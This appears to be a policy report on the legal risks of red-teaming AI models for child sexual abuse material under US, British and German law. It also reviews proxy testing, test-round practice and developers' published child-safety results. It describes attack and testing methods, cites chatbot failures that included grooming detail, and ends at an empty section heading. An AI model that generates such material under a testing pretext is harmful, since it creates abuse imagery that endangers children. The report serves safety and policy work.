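The most important American case on AI-generated CSAM so far began in October 2023, when Meta reported to the CyberTipline that an Instagram user had sent a minor what appeared to be AI-generated abuse images. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene depictions of minors under section 1466A, and with transferring obscene material to a minor. They later conceded that none of the charged images showed a real child.

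Anderegg asked the district court to dismiss every charge. *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) reports that Chief Judge James Peterson dismissed only the possession charge in February 2025. He relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state can't punish someone merely for possessing obscenity at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court allowed states to ban home possession of real CSAM to protect the children in it. Peterson held that Anderegg's situation was closer to Stanley's because no real child was involved.

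The production charge survived. *Stanley* concerned possession and did not mention production, and in the 55 years since, the Supreme Court had never recognised a right to produce obscenity. The distribution and transfer charges also survived. The government appealed against the dismissal of the possession charge.

A three-judge Seventh Circuit panel upheld the dismissal on 25 August 2026. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Lee (2026) wrote for the court that the question was a narrow one about possession at home. The government argued that *Stanley* didn't apply because Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the software from the internet. Lee replied that the charge still punished Anderegg for what he had in his house, and agreed with the district court that Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The court also didn't accept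 that *Stanley* was only about pictures of adults, because that decision was based on the privacy of the home.

The government therefore needed a reason strong enough to override the right. It cited grooming, the normalisation of abuse, the market for real CSAM and the difficulty of telling real images from synthetic ones. Lee found that the Supreme Court had rejected each of these arguments in *Ashcroft*. That 2002 decision had left room for evidence of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse, but the government mostly repeated its old arguments. The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive.

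The judges expressed "misgivings" about applying *Ashcroft* to modern image generators, but wrote that only the Supreme Court can change the rule. LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the opinion and a concurrence by Lee, which a second judge joined. Lee invited the Supreme Court to give guidance in a suitable case and raised an argument that the government hadn't made: researchers have found hundreds of CSAM images in a major training dataset, so demand for AI-generated images might increase demand for real ones to train on. The record did not contain enough evidence to decide this.

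In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Calvert (2026) agrees that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law. The ordinary deadline for asking the Court to review the ruling was 23 November 2026, though the government could have obtained an extension. No petition appears to have been reported by early December.

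The ruling gives a company's testers almost no protection because it covers only possession, and a tester has to produce an image before possessing it. Pfefferkorn made the same point about the district court's decision, noting that someone who uses a model at home to generate such images can still be prosecuted for producing them.

At an earlier stage of the Whorley case, the district court held in *United States v. Whorley* (2005) that *Stanley*, which protects possessing obscene material at home, couldn't possibly extend to downloading it on a computer in a government office. The same is probably true of a private office, given how much weight *Stanley* puts on the home. An employee working from home has a slightly better argument for the copy on a laptop, but loses that advantage once the laptop sends the image to the company's servers. The Seventh Circuit's decision also assumes that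 no real child appears in the picture, and it binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, not in California, where most of the large American AI companies are.

### British offences before 2026

A defendant in Britain could not have made Anderegg's argument. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) explains that American constitutional law on this point has no real counterpart there. British law also sets a lower threshold. In England and Wales, the main offences cover "indecent" photographs of children, so the prosecution need not show that an image is obscene or sexually explicit. Since 1994, these offences have also covered "pseudo-photographs", images that appear to be photographs, however they were made.

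| What the tester does | Offence before 2026 | Maximum sentence | Defence of "legitimate reason" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generates or knowingly downloads a realistic image | Making an indecent pseudo-photograph (Protection of Children Act 1978) | 10 years | No |
| Shows or sends it to a colleague | Showing or distributing it (same Act) | 10 years | Yes |
| Stores it | Possession (Criminal Justice Act 1988) | 5 years | Yes |
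| Stores an obscene cartoon or drawing | Possessing a prohibited image (Coroners and Justice Act 2009) | 3 years | Yes |

The gap in the first row makes testing difficult. A tester with a legitimate reason could keep an illegal image and show it to a colleague, but had no such defence for making it. The 1978 Act does excuse making an image where that is necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and a developer could argue that red-teaming prevents crime. But the developer would have to show that making the image was necessary, and the government evidently didn't think this exception was enough, since it later proposed a new one.

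Even where the legitimate-reason defence applies, courts have been sceptical of it. In *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), a university lecturer said he had collected indecent images for research. The High Court said that magistrates should ask whether a defendant was a genuine researcher with no alternative to possessing such material. A company's testers would find it much easier than a lone academic to show that their work was genuine. They could find it harder to show that they had no alternative, especially if a lawful test would have answered the same question.

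Under *R v Smith* and *R v Jayson* (2002), a person makes an indecent image of a child in English law only if the act is deliberate and they know that the image is, or is likely to be, an indecent image of a child. This qualifies the IWF's warning that testers who inadvertently created such images would commit an offence. Someone whose innocent request unexpectedly produced one would have had a defence, but a red-teamer testing for that failure would have struggled to argue that it was unlikely. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 changed the position for authorised testers.

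### Germany and the people responsible for a model

The American and British offences apply mostly to the person using the model. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) examined when German law could also hold people criminally liable for releasing a model that someone else misuses. Their conclusions give those people a reason to test their models but offer testers little legal protection.

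Two computer scientists wrote a basic scenario in which a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose image model and deliberately generates realistic CSAM with it. The developer took state-of-the-art precautions during training but has no control over the downloaded copy, and the terms of use don't mention CSAM. The researchers then varied details such as the model's purpose, its safeguards and how the developer released it. Two public prosecutors who specialise in cybercrime and two legal scholars assessed each version, with each pair working separately at first. They disagreed on some points and settled them in discussion.

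Under German law, the user is the main offender in the basic scenario. The person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding and abetting, but only if they acted with intent, which includes foreseeing a crime as possible and accepting the risk. Carelessness isn't enough. Companies can't commit crimes, so liability falls on an individual, such as a chief executive, an independent developer or an academic who published the model.

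| What the researchers varied | Effect on the person responsible for the model |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against CSAM | State-of-the-art safeguards make liability unlikely; weak or missing ones suggest that the person accepted the risk |
| Terms of use that ban CSAM | No protection, and the ban may show that the person foresaw the misuse |
| Nudity as a stated purpose | Helps to prove intent |
| Changes to the model by someone else | Liability shifts mainly to whoever changed it last |
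| A hosted service instead of a download | The provider may learn of misuse, and then has to act on it |
| Storing, sharing or selling users' images | Can lead to further offences once the provider knows that they include CSAM |
| Cartoon-like output | Reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because some users will intend to publish the images |
| Servers or users outside Germany | No guarantee of safety, since German prosecutors can pursue these offences worldwide |

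Apart from whether it involved nudity, a model's purpose did not affect the analysis, which came out the same for a tool that makes furniture catalogues as for one that puts people in advertisements. The safeguards have to be state of the art when a user gains access to the model. For an open-weight model, that means the day of the download, however long ago the developer published it. For a hosted service, it means the time of each request. A researcher who leaves an old model in a public archive could therefore face greater legal risk each year.

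Mojica-Hanke and colleagues recommend red-teaming as one safeguard, but they don't analyse whether the red-teamer commits an offence. By their reasoning, a tester who deliberately generates a realistic image is in the same position as the user, who is the main offender. The German criminal code exempts some acts, including possession, that serve only official or professional duties. It is unclear whether a court would accept red-teaming as such a duty.

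The results of a test could also affect the provider's own liability. A company that finds a serious failure and releases the model anyway makes it much easier to prove that it accepted the risk. Declining to test gives little protection, though, because a prosecutor can treat missing safeguards as acceptance of the risk, and technically experienced people will struggle to claim that misuse never occurred to them. For a company that is willing to fix what it finds, German law seems on balance to favour testing.

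This is the interpretation of four lawyers, and the researchers acknowledge that others may disagree. The researchers knew of no pending criminal case against the provider of a generative model, but they point to a precedent from the early internet. In 1998, a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because customers had used the service to access CSAM. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year, but German legislation did not clarify internet providers' legal position until 2007.

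## The view that testing should use lawful proxies only

A proxy test is a lawful test whose result testers take as evidence about an ability they can't lawfully test directly. For example, running Grok's editing tool on photographs of adult volunteers would have been a proxy test. On one view, developers should run only proxy tests and never try to make a model produce CSAM, even to prove that it can.

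Few organisations defend testing only with lawful proxies as a permanent principle, and many companies do it because the law leaves them little choice. The Tech Coalition, an industry association, gives the fullest account of the approach in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026). It advises companies to test with content and scenarios they can lawfully use, but concedes that legal limits reduce what testing can reveal and asks policymakers for laws that allow robust testing. OpenAI complained in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) that American law forbids red-teaming with CSAM, even simulated CSAM, and that this makes safeguards harder to validate. By April 2026, in *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI*, it was asking for legal protection for good-faith "image-based red teaming". The case for using only proxies is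 nonetheless stronger than the small number of defenders suggests.

### The case for never producing illegal material

A direct test that succeeds creates a new abuse image. The image may resemble a real child without the tester knowing, and every stored copy can leak. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that when the company sent its image generator hostile requests covering categories such as violence and sexual content, 685 of the 3,112 resulting images broke its rules. A direct CSAM test of the same size, with only a tenth of that failure rate, would create about 70 abuse images, and the developer would have to repeat the test on the next version.

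Proxy tests also need no exemption from the criminal law, so a company can start now instead of waiting for a legislature to pass one. An exemption in one country would not protect a colleague in another who opens the same file. Defendants caught with abuse images have also claimed to be doing research, and a broad exemption for testing would make that excuse easier to use. This argument is weaker against an exemption limited to a few named bodies.

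Staff who run proxy tests are much less likely to see abuse images, and small developers and outside researchers can run many of the same tests as large companies. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* describes an independent benchmark that covers 25 kinds of risk to children who use chatbots. On average, the models failed in nearly half of the scenarios. The benchmark's subject is broader than CSAM, but it shows how much outsiders can test without special permission.

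Help for small companies is also becoming easier to find. The Tech Coalition's *Addressing AI-generated child sexual exploitation and abuse* offers a five-question risk check and a free support programme. It also acknowledges that many companies still lack basic practices such as red-teaming. OpenAI gives approved organisations free access to a CSAM classifier if they can review what it flags and report it to NCMEC. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes a free tool for both reviewing and reporting.

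Outside testers don't always use lawful proxies. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit Technical Brief* (2026) reports 420 multi-turn attempts to get harmful content from leading chatbots, about 35% of which succeeded. The audit covered six of seven categories of harm and left out CSAM because of its legal status. Lawful proxies may have been available for at least part of that category, so legal uncertainty seems to discourage lawful tests as well as unlawful ones.

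The main argument for proxies is that a developer can act on them without further proof. If a model can depict children and can also produce adult sexual content, the developer can assume it could combine the two and add protections. Generating an abuse image to confirm this would add little if the developer would take the same precautions either way.

Proxy testing works well for deciding whether a model needs safeguards, but less well for finding out whether the safeguards succeeded. Many capable image models would fail such a cautious test, so a developer can't use it to learn which of two versions is safer, or whether retraining has broken the link between the two abilities while leaving each intact. A developer that relies on retraining therefore has much more to gain from a direct test than a developer that removed all sexual content from its training data.

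### What each kind of test can and can't show

Testers send a language model harmful written requests and count how often it refuses. They also send harmless requests on the same subject, such as a parent's question about the warning signs of grooming, to check that the model doesn't refuse people it should help. Single requests are easy to repeat, but a real user can continue the conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a second test in which policy experts specify a user's persona and aims, and another AI model plays that user through a long conversation.

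A model may be able to do much more than its refusals suggest. Someone who can fine-tune it may be able to remove the refusals and keep the ability. The test also doesn't measure whether a model can produce images, and it carries some legal risk, because a model that fails it may write something obscene.

With the image generator disconnected, testers can measure the recall and precision of a filter that screens requests before generation, but they can't see what the generator would have produced from the requests that got through. They will also miss innocuous requests that lead to abusive images, because a filter that lets those through appears to be working correctly.

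OpenAI's test of its image generator suggests how much a developer can miss by testing with the generator disconnected. The company let the model generate images, identified those that broke its rules, and counted how many each filter would have stopped. The request filter caught 77% in standard mode but only 48% in "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons and can search the web before drawing. Calculating either percentage requires a set of rule-breaking images, which a developer can't lawfully make for CSAM.

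The filter that checks finished images is usually a classifier, a model that sorts images into categories. Testers can lawfully run it on adult sexual content and ordinary photographs of children. This gives a good measure of false alarms, such as flagged family pictures from the beach, but only an indirect measure of how much CSAM the classifier would catch.

Some detectors themselves rely on a proxy, combining a model that recognises nudity with one that estimates age. In *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) point out that these systems can miss abuse images in which the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit. A test set assembled from the same two signals would probably miss those images too, so the detector would score higher than it should.

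A developer can avoid this problem by working with an organisation that already holds abuse images lawfully. François and colleagues propose that bodies such as NCMEC or the IWF run closed evaluation servers. Developers would submit a classifier and receive its scores without access to the images. This method creates no new abuse material, so it respects the main principle behind the proxies-only view, although it isn't strictly a proxy test. Testing an image generator this way would violate that principle, because the model would have to make new images to be scored.

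One approach tests two abilities separately, with the generator's filters off. The first test measures how well the model depicts children in ordinary scenes. The second, kept strictly apart from the first and limited to adults, measures whether the model can produce sexual content. If either ability is missing, perhaps because the developer removed that concept from the training data (concept filtering), the result is reassuring about the model as released, though fine-tuning may restore that ability. If both are present, the tests can't show whether the model would combine them.

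**Combinations of harmless concepts.** Testers ask for pairings that are unlikely to appear in the training data, such as a walrus conducting an orchestra, and count how many come out correctly. A high score suggests that the model can draw combinations it hasn't seen. But the test overstates the risk if the developer trained the model to avoid only the dangerous pairing, and it may understate the risk if the harmless pairings were harder to draw. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* reports that researchers have also developed a way to check a model for harmful abilities without generating anything.

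### How a test round is organised

Lawyers and child-safety specialists should review the written scope of each round of testing before it begins. The Tech Coalition wants these experts to decide which risks the company can test directly and which need a proxy. The scope should name the countries where the testers and servers are, because the same output may be legal in one and criminal in another. It should also list what testers may not ask for, because good red-teamers improvise, and one who has nearly made a safeguard fail will be tempted to try another variation. Companies without the expertise can hire it. Thorn's *The Importance of Child Safety Red Teaming for Your AI Company* advertises a specialist service with an endorsement from an OpenAI manager.

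The coalition's guidance doesn't say when to stop testing, which is a serious omission for anyone running a round. A sensible rule would end a line of testing as soon as one output could reasonably be mistaken for CSAM, and preferably earlier, when the outputs begin to move in that direction. The rule should cover every tester working on that line and any automated job, since an unattended program could produce hundreds more images overnight. One such output is enough to show that there is a problem, and anyone who continues after it can't claim that the next one was unexpected.

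For each attempt, testers should record the model version, which filters were on, the request, the result and the grade. The total number of attempts matters as much as the number of failures. The coalition notes that 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts is very different from 500 in 10 million. Records should also separate manual from automated testing. A skilled tester may find a weakness that no automated test would, but the failure rate in that person's tests isn't an estimate of how often the model fails in general.

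Graders need consistent criteria that distinguish types and levels of harm. A model that repeats general information from a child-protection leaflet has not failed as badly as one that gives an abuser practical instructions, but a simple tally would count each as one failure. Grading is also prone to error. In its test of image filters, OpenAI used an AI grader and took the consensus of ten judgements on each image.

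The company should decide who receives serious findings and who can delay a release before testing produces any such findings. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends a written playbook that says who reviews reports, how to escalate urgent cases and who makes the decisions. The advice is about abuse by a product's users, but a test team needs to settle the same questions.

Lawful tests can still produce illegal material by accident. The tester should then stop and tell a designated person, without copying the image or sending it to anyone. That person can restrict access to the system and bring in a lawyer, who decides what the company must preserve. The Tech Coalition says that companies must report illegal material found in red-teaming to NCMEC or the relevant authority, though the American statute does not clearly impose that duty. Its standard template for these reports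 states that the content came from a test and that there is no suspect or victim of the usual kind.

### What developers publish

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 has some of the most detailed child-safety results from a major developer. The company tested the model alone and then on its consumer website, claude.ai, where a system prompt (instructions the model receives before each conversation) adds safety guidance. Anthropic switched off the other protections it uses in its live products.

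| Child-safety test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Model alone | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful single requests handled safely | 99.90% | 99.98% |
| Harmless single requests refused | 0% | 0.17% |
| Long conversations handled appropriately | 84% (± 6) | 100% |

In about one in six long conversations, the model alone did something that graders considered inappropriate, although the first row by itself makes the problem look almost solved. In some of these conversations, it gave operational detail about subjects such as grooming tactics. Anthropic argues that the answers would not meaningfully help an abuser because protective literature contains the same level of detail. That may be right, but outsiders can't judge without seeing the conversations.

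The perfect score on claude.ai also calls for some caution. If the six-point margin is an ordinary 95% interval, the test involved roughly 140 conversations, and no failures in that many is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%.

The difference between the two columns matters to other companies that build products on the model, because they get the results in the left-hand column unless they add their own safeguards. In June, Anthropic acknowledged that the previous generation had room for improvement in some areas of child safety. It said a new system prompt had dealt with most of the problem and that it was working on fixes in training. By September, the model alone scored no better in long conversations than its predecessors, which had scored 88% and 89%, though the difference is within the margin of error.

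The card also covers requests for technical help building systems that would make or distribute abuse material. A few responses gave some assistance, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. Claude produces only text, so none of these results concern image generation.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives headline figures that pool harmful requests of many kinds. The model violated its rules in about 0% of ordinary harmful chats and in 1–2% of those in which a user tried to talk it out of them. Pooled figures can hide a weak category. If 2% of the requests concerned child safety, the model could comply with half of them and add only one percentage point to the total.

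The card for OpenAI's image generator also pools its categories. The request filter and the image filter together caught 96.1% of the rule-breaking images in standard mode and 87.5% in thinking mode. OpenAI also reports the share of all generated images that were either harmless or blocked, which is about 99% in both modes, but the lower figures are more informative about the filters. The company says that it runs separate evaluations for "higher-risk categories around minors" but publishes no results from them, so the card has no separate figure for child sexual abuse material.

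OpenAI has been more open about detection. In November 2026 it released a CSAM classifier that NCMEC had helped it train and evaluate on restricted data from past cases. The model card breaks down the results by estimated age, race and sex. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the main signal detected about 61% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups. A test on lawful photographs might have shown signs of this gap but could not have measured it. Other providers of such classifiers don't publish model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether theirs perform better or worse.

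Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images uploaded by users, the classifier would flag 48% fewer pictures than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Reviewers at fal, one of the first companies to try the classifier, confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. These results are useful to a company choosing a filter, but they don't show how readily any model produces the material.

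Some companies describe their testing without giving results. According to *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026), the video-generation company Runway tests text, image, video and audio "to the extent legally permissible". Runway sent 516 reports to NCMEC in 2025 but doesn't say whether any came from its own tests. The Tech Coalition's *Transparency reporting for generative AI* recommends separating reports that come from testing from reports about users. It also encourages developers to disclose how they red-team and what size of model update triggers a new evaluation.

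One of the worst published failure rates comes from documents in a New Mexico court case. They showed that a Meta chatbot had failed 66.8% of the company's internal tests on child sexual exploitation, according to gmt8press' *Internal testing by Meta shows that their AI chatbot failed* (2026). The percentage alone doesn't show how hostile the requests were, how serious the failures were or whether the public ever used the version tested.

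The Tech Coalition warns that treating a high failure count as proof of a dangerous model will discourage companies from testing thoroughly. Its member companies fund it and benefit if the public reads their failures charitably, but the warning is reasonable because a company that never looks for failures has none to report. This is a good reason to publish failure counts with the number of attempts, the severity of the failures and the changes that followed, rather than leave the counts out.

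## The view that testers need protection from prosecution

People who want legal protection for testers mostly accept that proxy tests are useful. They object that criminal law sets the limit on testing, even when a direct test would show something a proxy can't. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) quotes Riana Pfefferkorn's complaint that red-teamers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders accept no such limit. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to create a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from liability for a defined activity if they meet set conditions. OpenAI and the British government want something similar.

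### What fear of prosecution prevents

Thorn gives the clearest account of tests that weren't run. David Rust-Smith, a machine-learning engineer there, told Mithani that the organisation would do more red-teaming if there weren't "so much uncertainty around which parts of this are risky". Thorn has specialists who follow offenders' methods, and its whole purpose is to protect children. If it can't tell which tests are legal, a start-up with no lawyer probably can't either.

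The law also slows the work that does go ahead. When one of Thorn's own models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners with permission to store and review CSAM. Software engineers normally make a change, check the result and try again, often several times a day. A developer trying to remove a dangerous ability from an image generator would face the same delay after every attempt, if it could find a partner to run the test.

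The UK Home Office told Parliament in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test whether a model can produce CSAM. It argued that developers therefore can't tell when a safeguard fails or verify that a fix worked. The point about fixes is the strongest part of the case, because proxy tests are weakest at verifying them.

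Few companies discuss this kind of testing in public, possibly because they fear the legal consequences. Anthropic told Mithani that in-house experts red-team its models for child sexual exploitation material, but gave no details. When companies keep their methods quiet, they can't learn from each other's mistakes, and outsiders can't tell which companies test carefully.

All of this is testimony from people who want the law to change. None of them cites a dangerous failure that testers missed because of the law, or a prosecution of a good-faith tester. A missed failure would be hard to cite, since nobody knows what a test they didn't run would have found. The lack of prosecutions is limited reassurance to an employee who risks a minimum of five years in prison, because it doesn't show what a prosecutor could do.

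The Grok episode is weak evidence that testers need protection, because a lawful test on adult volunteers would have exposed the fault. A safe harbour would matter more to a developer that needs to know whether retraining has worked.

### Four ways to protect testers in the United States

Pfefferkorn considers four instruments that could protect testers from federal prosecution. They differ in whom they could cover and how easily a later government could undo them.

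| Instrument | Whom it could protect | How long it would last | What it would leave exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress | Anyone who meets its conditions | Until Congress changes it | State charges, unless Congress overrides state law |
| Public letter or policy from the Justice Department | Anyone it describes | Until the department withdraws it | State charges and private lawsuits |
| Executive order | Anyone it describes | Until a president revokes it | State charges and private lawsuits |
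| Private agreement with the Justice Department | The company that signs it | As long as its terms provide | Every other tester, as well as state charges and private lawsuits |

Only Congress can change what counts as a federal crime, and Pfefferkorn thinks legislation would do the most good. She recommends a short, narrow bill like the REPORT Act, which passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House on a voice vote. A safe harbour would probably be harder to pass, because it would relieve companies of liability, whereas the REPORT Act made them keep evidence for longer.

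A Justice Department letter also has a precedent. In 2022 the department announced that it would not charge people for "good-faith security research" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Before then, a researcher who found a security hole had a reason to keep quiet about it. A similar policy for child-safety testing wouldn't need a vote in Congress, so it could take effect sooner than a new law.

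A letter offers limited protection because the conduct remains a crime. A new administration can withdraw the policy, and federal law sets no time limit for prosecuting offences under section 2252A. A tester could therefore face charges years later for a test that the department once said it would tolerate. Courts sometimes accept a defendant's reliance on an official assurance as a defence, but few employees would want to depend on that. Section 2252A also lets people harmed by these offences sue, and the department can't waive their claims.

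An executive order could direct several agencies at once, but it would be no more secure, because a later president could revoke it. President Trump revoked President Biden's orders on AI within days of taking office. One of those orders had led to a report that called for more research into red-teaming for CSAM and noted the legal barriers to it.

A private agreement could be the most precise of the four, since it could name the staff and machines and cap the number of images. But the department would have to negotiate with each company separately, which Pfefferkorn points out doesn't scale. The companies with the most lawyers would probably get agreements first, and an independent researcher might never get one.

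In April 2026, OpenAI requested federal protection that would involve testing with the Justice Department, but it didn't name a pending bill or choose among the four instruments. The department's involvement could make a safe harbour more credible, since prosecutors would know about a test before it happened. It could also recreate the bottleneck of private agreements if every test needed individual approval.

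### Arkansas and the other states

Testers in the United States also have to consider state law. By August 2025, 45 states had laws against AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM, according to figures OpenAI cites from the campaign group Enough Abuse. States had passed more than half of those laws in 2024 and 2025.

Arkansas is one of the few states known to have considered testers. Its law on possessing CSAM includes an exemption for adversarial testing (another name for red-teaming), Mithani reports. A qualifying tester has some protection from a state possession charge but none from a federal one, because a state can't exempt anyone from a federal crime. The exemption doesn't bind other states either, which matters if the tester works in Arkansas but the server is in Virginia. For now it is more useful as a model for other legislatures than as protection for a company. It would become much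 more useful if Congress passed a federal safe harbour that left state offences in place.

OpenAI wants every state to protect good-faith safety research and red-teaming, along with work to detect and report child exploitation, preserve evidence and develop protective technology, but not negligent, reckless or unlawful conduct. Excluding negligence would give companies a good reason to store test images carefully. It would also leave employees unsure whether they were protected, because prosecutors and courts would wait until something went wrong to decide whether they had been careful enough. A statute could reduce that uncertainty by listing the precautions that are sufficient.

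Another of OpenAI's recommendations could increase the legal risk to testers if a state adopted it alone. OpenAI asks states to make clear that attempting to produce CSAM is a crime even when a safeguard blocks the request, which it says would support action against offenders who "repeatedly test safeguards". Red-teamers also test safeguards repeatedly, as part of their job. Good-faith testers could still argue that they had no criminal intent, but they would have to rely on that argument even when a test produced no image. A state that creates such an offence should pass the exemption with it.

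### Britain's image-generator offence

Britain has gone further than the United States by passing a law that anticipates direct testing, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Sections 72 to 74 create an offence that could cover some kinds of testing, and section 111 lets ministers protect testers they authorise.

Under sections 72 to 74, it is an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images or making them easier to create. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence could cover a complete model, a small fine-tuning file or a website. The maximum sentence is five years.

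The three sections apply to England and Wales, Northern Ireland and Scotland respectively. The Scottish section covers tools for making indecent photographs and images that look like photographs. The other two also cover tools for making prohibited images, such as obscene drawings.

The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the tool to do, so a general-purpose image model shouldn't count merely because it could produce CSAM. In a factsheet also titled *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the government says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse. A factsheet doesn't bind a court, but the wording of the Act supports this one.

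Testers who alter a model face a greater risk of prosecution. A developer about to publish a model's weights would want to know how easily an offender could fine-tune it to produce CSAM. The most direct way to find out is to fine-tune a copy for that purpose, but under the new offence, adapting the copy would be a crime even if the tester never generated an image.

The Act provides a defence for anyone who can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime anywhere in the world. This defence is easier to establish than the exception in the Protection of Children Act 1978, which also requires the tester to show that the act was necessary. But the new defence covers only the image-generator offence, so a charity might lawfully keep a model it found on an offender's forum and still commit a crime by running it.

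The intelligence agencies and Ofcom have separate defences. Ofcom's defence covers people it engages and people who assist it with its online safety work, so it could protect an outside laboratory that examines an abusive model for the regulator.

A platform that hosts other people's models doesn't commit the offence by storing one if it didn't know what the model was for and removes it promptly once it knows. That is fair to a platform that an offender deceives, but it could also tempt a badly run platform not to investigate its models, because learning what a model is for creates a duty to act. A director or manager who consents to or connives at a company's offence is also guilty.

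### The power to authorise testers

The first version of the bill would have let ministers authorise tests only to investigate models built to make CSAM. That would have covered an expert examining an offender's tool, but not a company checking its own product. In November 2025, the Home office minister Lord Hanson proposed replacing it with a wider power, which became section 111 (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*).

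Section 111 allows the Secretary of State to make regulations giving authorised testers a defence to listed offences. The defence can apply to testing whether someone built a technology to create prohibited material or whether anyone could use it to do so. The power therefore covers ordinary commercial models, including unreleased ones.

The defence can also cover activities "in connection with" a test, which should include storing an output and showing it to a colleague for grading. It is less clear whether the defence covers using the output to train a better filter. A developer would say that testing is meant to improve the safeguards, but the section defines the purpose as finding out what the technology can do.

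Section 112 lists the offences to which the regulations can provide a defence. Without such a defence, much ordinary testing could break the law in England and Wales.

| Offence on the list | What a tester might do that needs protection |
|---|---|
| Making, showing or possessing indecent photographs of children | Generate a realistic image, share it for grading or keep it |
| Possessing prohibited images of children | Keep an obscene drawing or cartoon |
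| Making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image-generator | Fine-tune a model to see how easily it becomes abusive, or examine an offender's model |
| Possessing a "paedophile manual" | Keep a chatbot's advice on how to abuse a child |
| Publishing obscene material or sending indecent messages over a public network | Send an output to another authorised tester |
| Creating, requesting or sharing intimate images of adults | Test whether an editing tool undresses people |
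| Possessing extreme pornography, or possessing or publishing images of strangulation | Test for other kinds of illegal pornography |

The power covers more than CSAM because the government also wants companies to test for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. It also covers text, to which the offence concerning manuals applies. Scotland and Northern Ireland have similar lists.

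The list omits a new offence, created by section 107 of the same Act, that covers pornography depicting sexual activity with someone who is under 16 or pretending to be. That offence has its own defence for people with a legitimate reason to possess or publish the image, so the omission may not matter much. Ministers can also add offences to the list.

### What has taken effect

Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, but they protect a tester only if the government has made regulations, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament, and the Secretary of State has authorised that tester. The government doesn't appear to have made any regulations under section 111 by early December 2026. Without them, a British company that deliberately makes its model generate an abuse image has no more protection than it had before the Act.

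The image-generator offence had not taken effect by late August 2026, when the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked sections 72 to 74 as not in force. Under section 255 of the Act, provisions start by default on a day that the Secretary of State chooses. In November, Powell's *MOJ circular* reported that four sections were now in force, including section 107 but not sections 72 to 74. It is unclear whether ministers have since brought those sections into force separately.

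If the government brings the offence into force before it makes the testing regulations, anyone who fine-tunes a model to test it will have to rely on the crime-prevention defence and hope that a court accepts it. The government could avoid this by bringing both into force on the same day.

The UK government says it is leaving the details to regulations because the technology changes quickly and ministers may need to authorise new testers without waiting for another Act. The drawback is that Parliament will vote on the scheme's rules but not on individual authorisations or their conditions. Section 111 doesn't require ministers to publish a list of authorised testers. Publishing one would let the public see whether the scheme was helping independent bodies as well as AI companies, though testers might need some protection against harassment.

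A British defence also applies only in Britain, so a company with staff in both Britain and the United States would have to keep the images in Britain and send only the scores to its American staff.

### Impostors

Someone who wants to make abuse images could claim to be testing a model. To prevent this, Pfefferkorn would limit immunity to people whom a particular company employs or has under contract. A prosecutor could check that quickly, and someone arrested with images on a home computer couldn't invent an employer after the fact.

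The British scheme would be stricter because testers would need permission before starting. According to *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation could receive it. The UK government could also authorise its own officials.

Both approaches deal well with false claims, but less well with an offender who gets a genuine testing job to see the images. An American statute that required only employment might even let an offender qualify by setting up a one-person company. Background checks would help, as would a rule against opening the images alone. The British regulations could make both conditions of authorisation.

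Tight limits also exclude some useful testers. An independent researcher may look for failures that a company would rather not find, and under Pfefferkorn's rule the company could refuse that researcher a contract. Under Section 111, the Secretary of State can authorise an outsider without the developer's agreement, but the outsider would still need access to the model, which a developer can easily withhold before release.

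### Leaks and deletion

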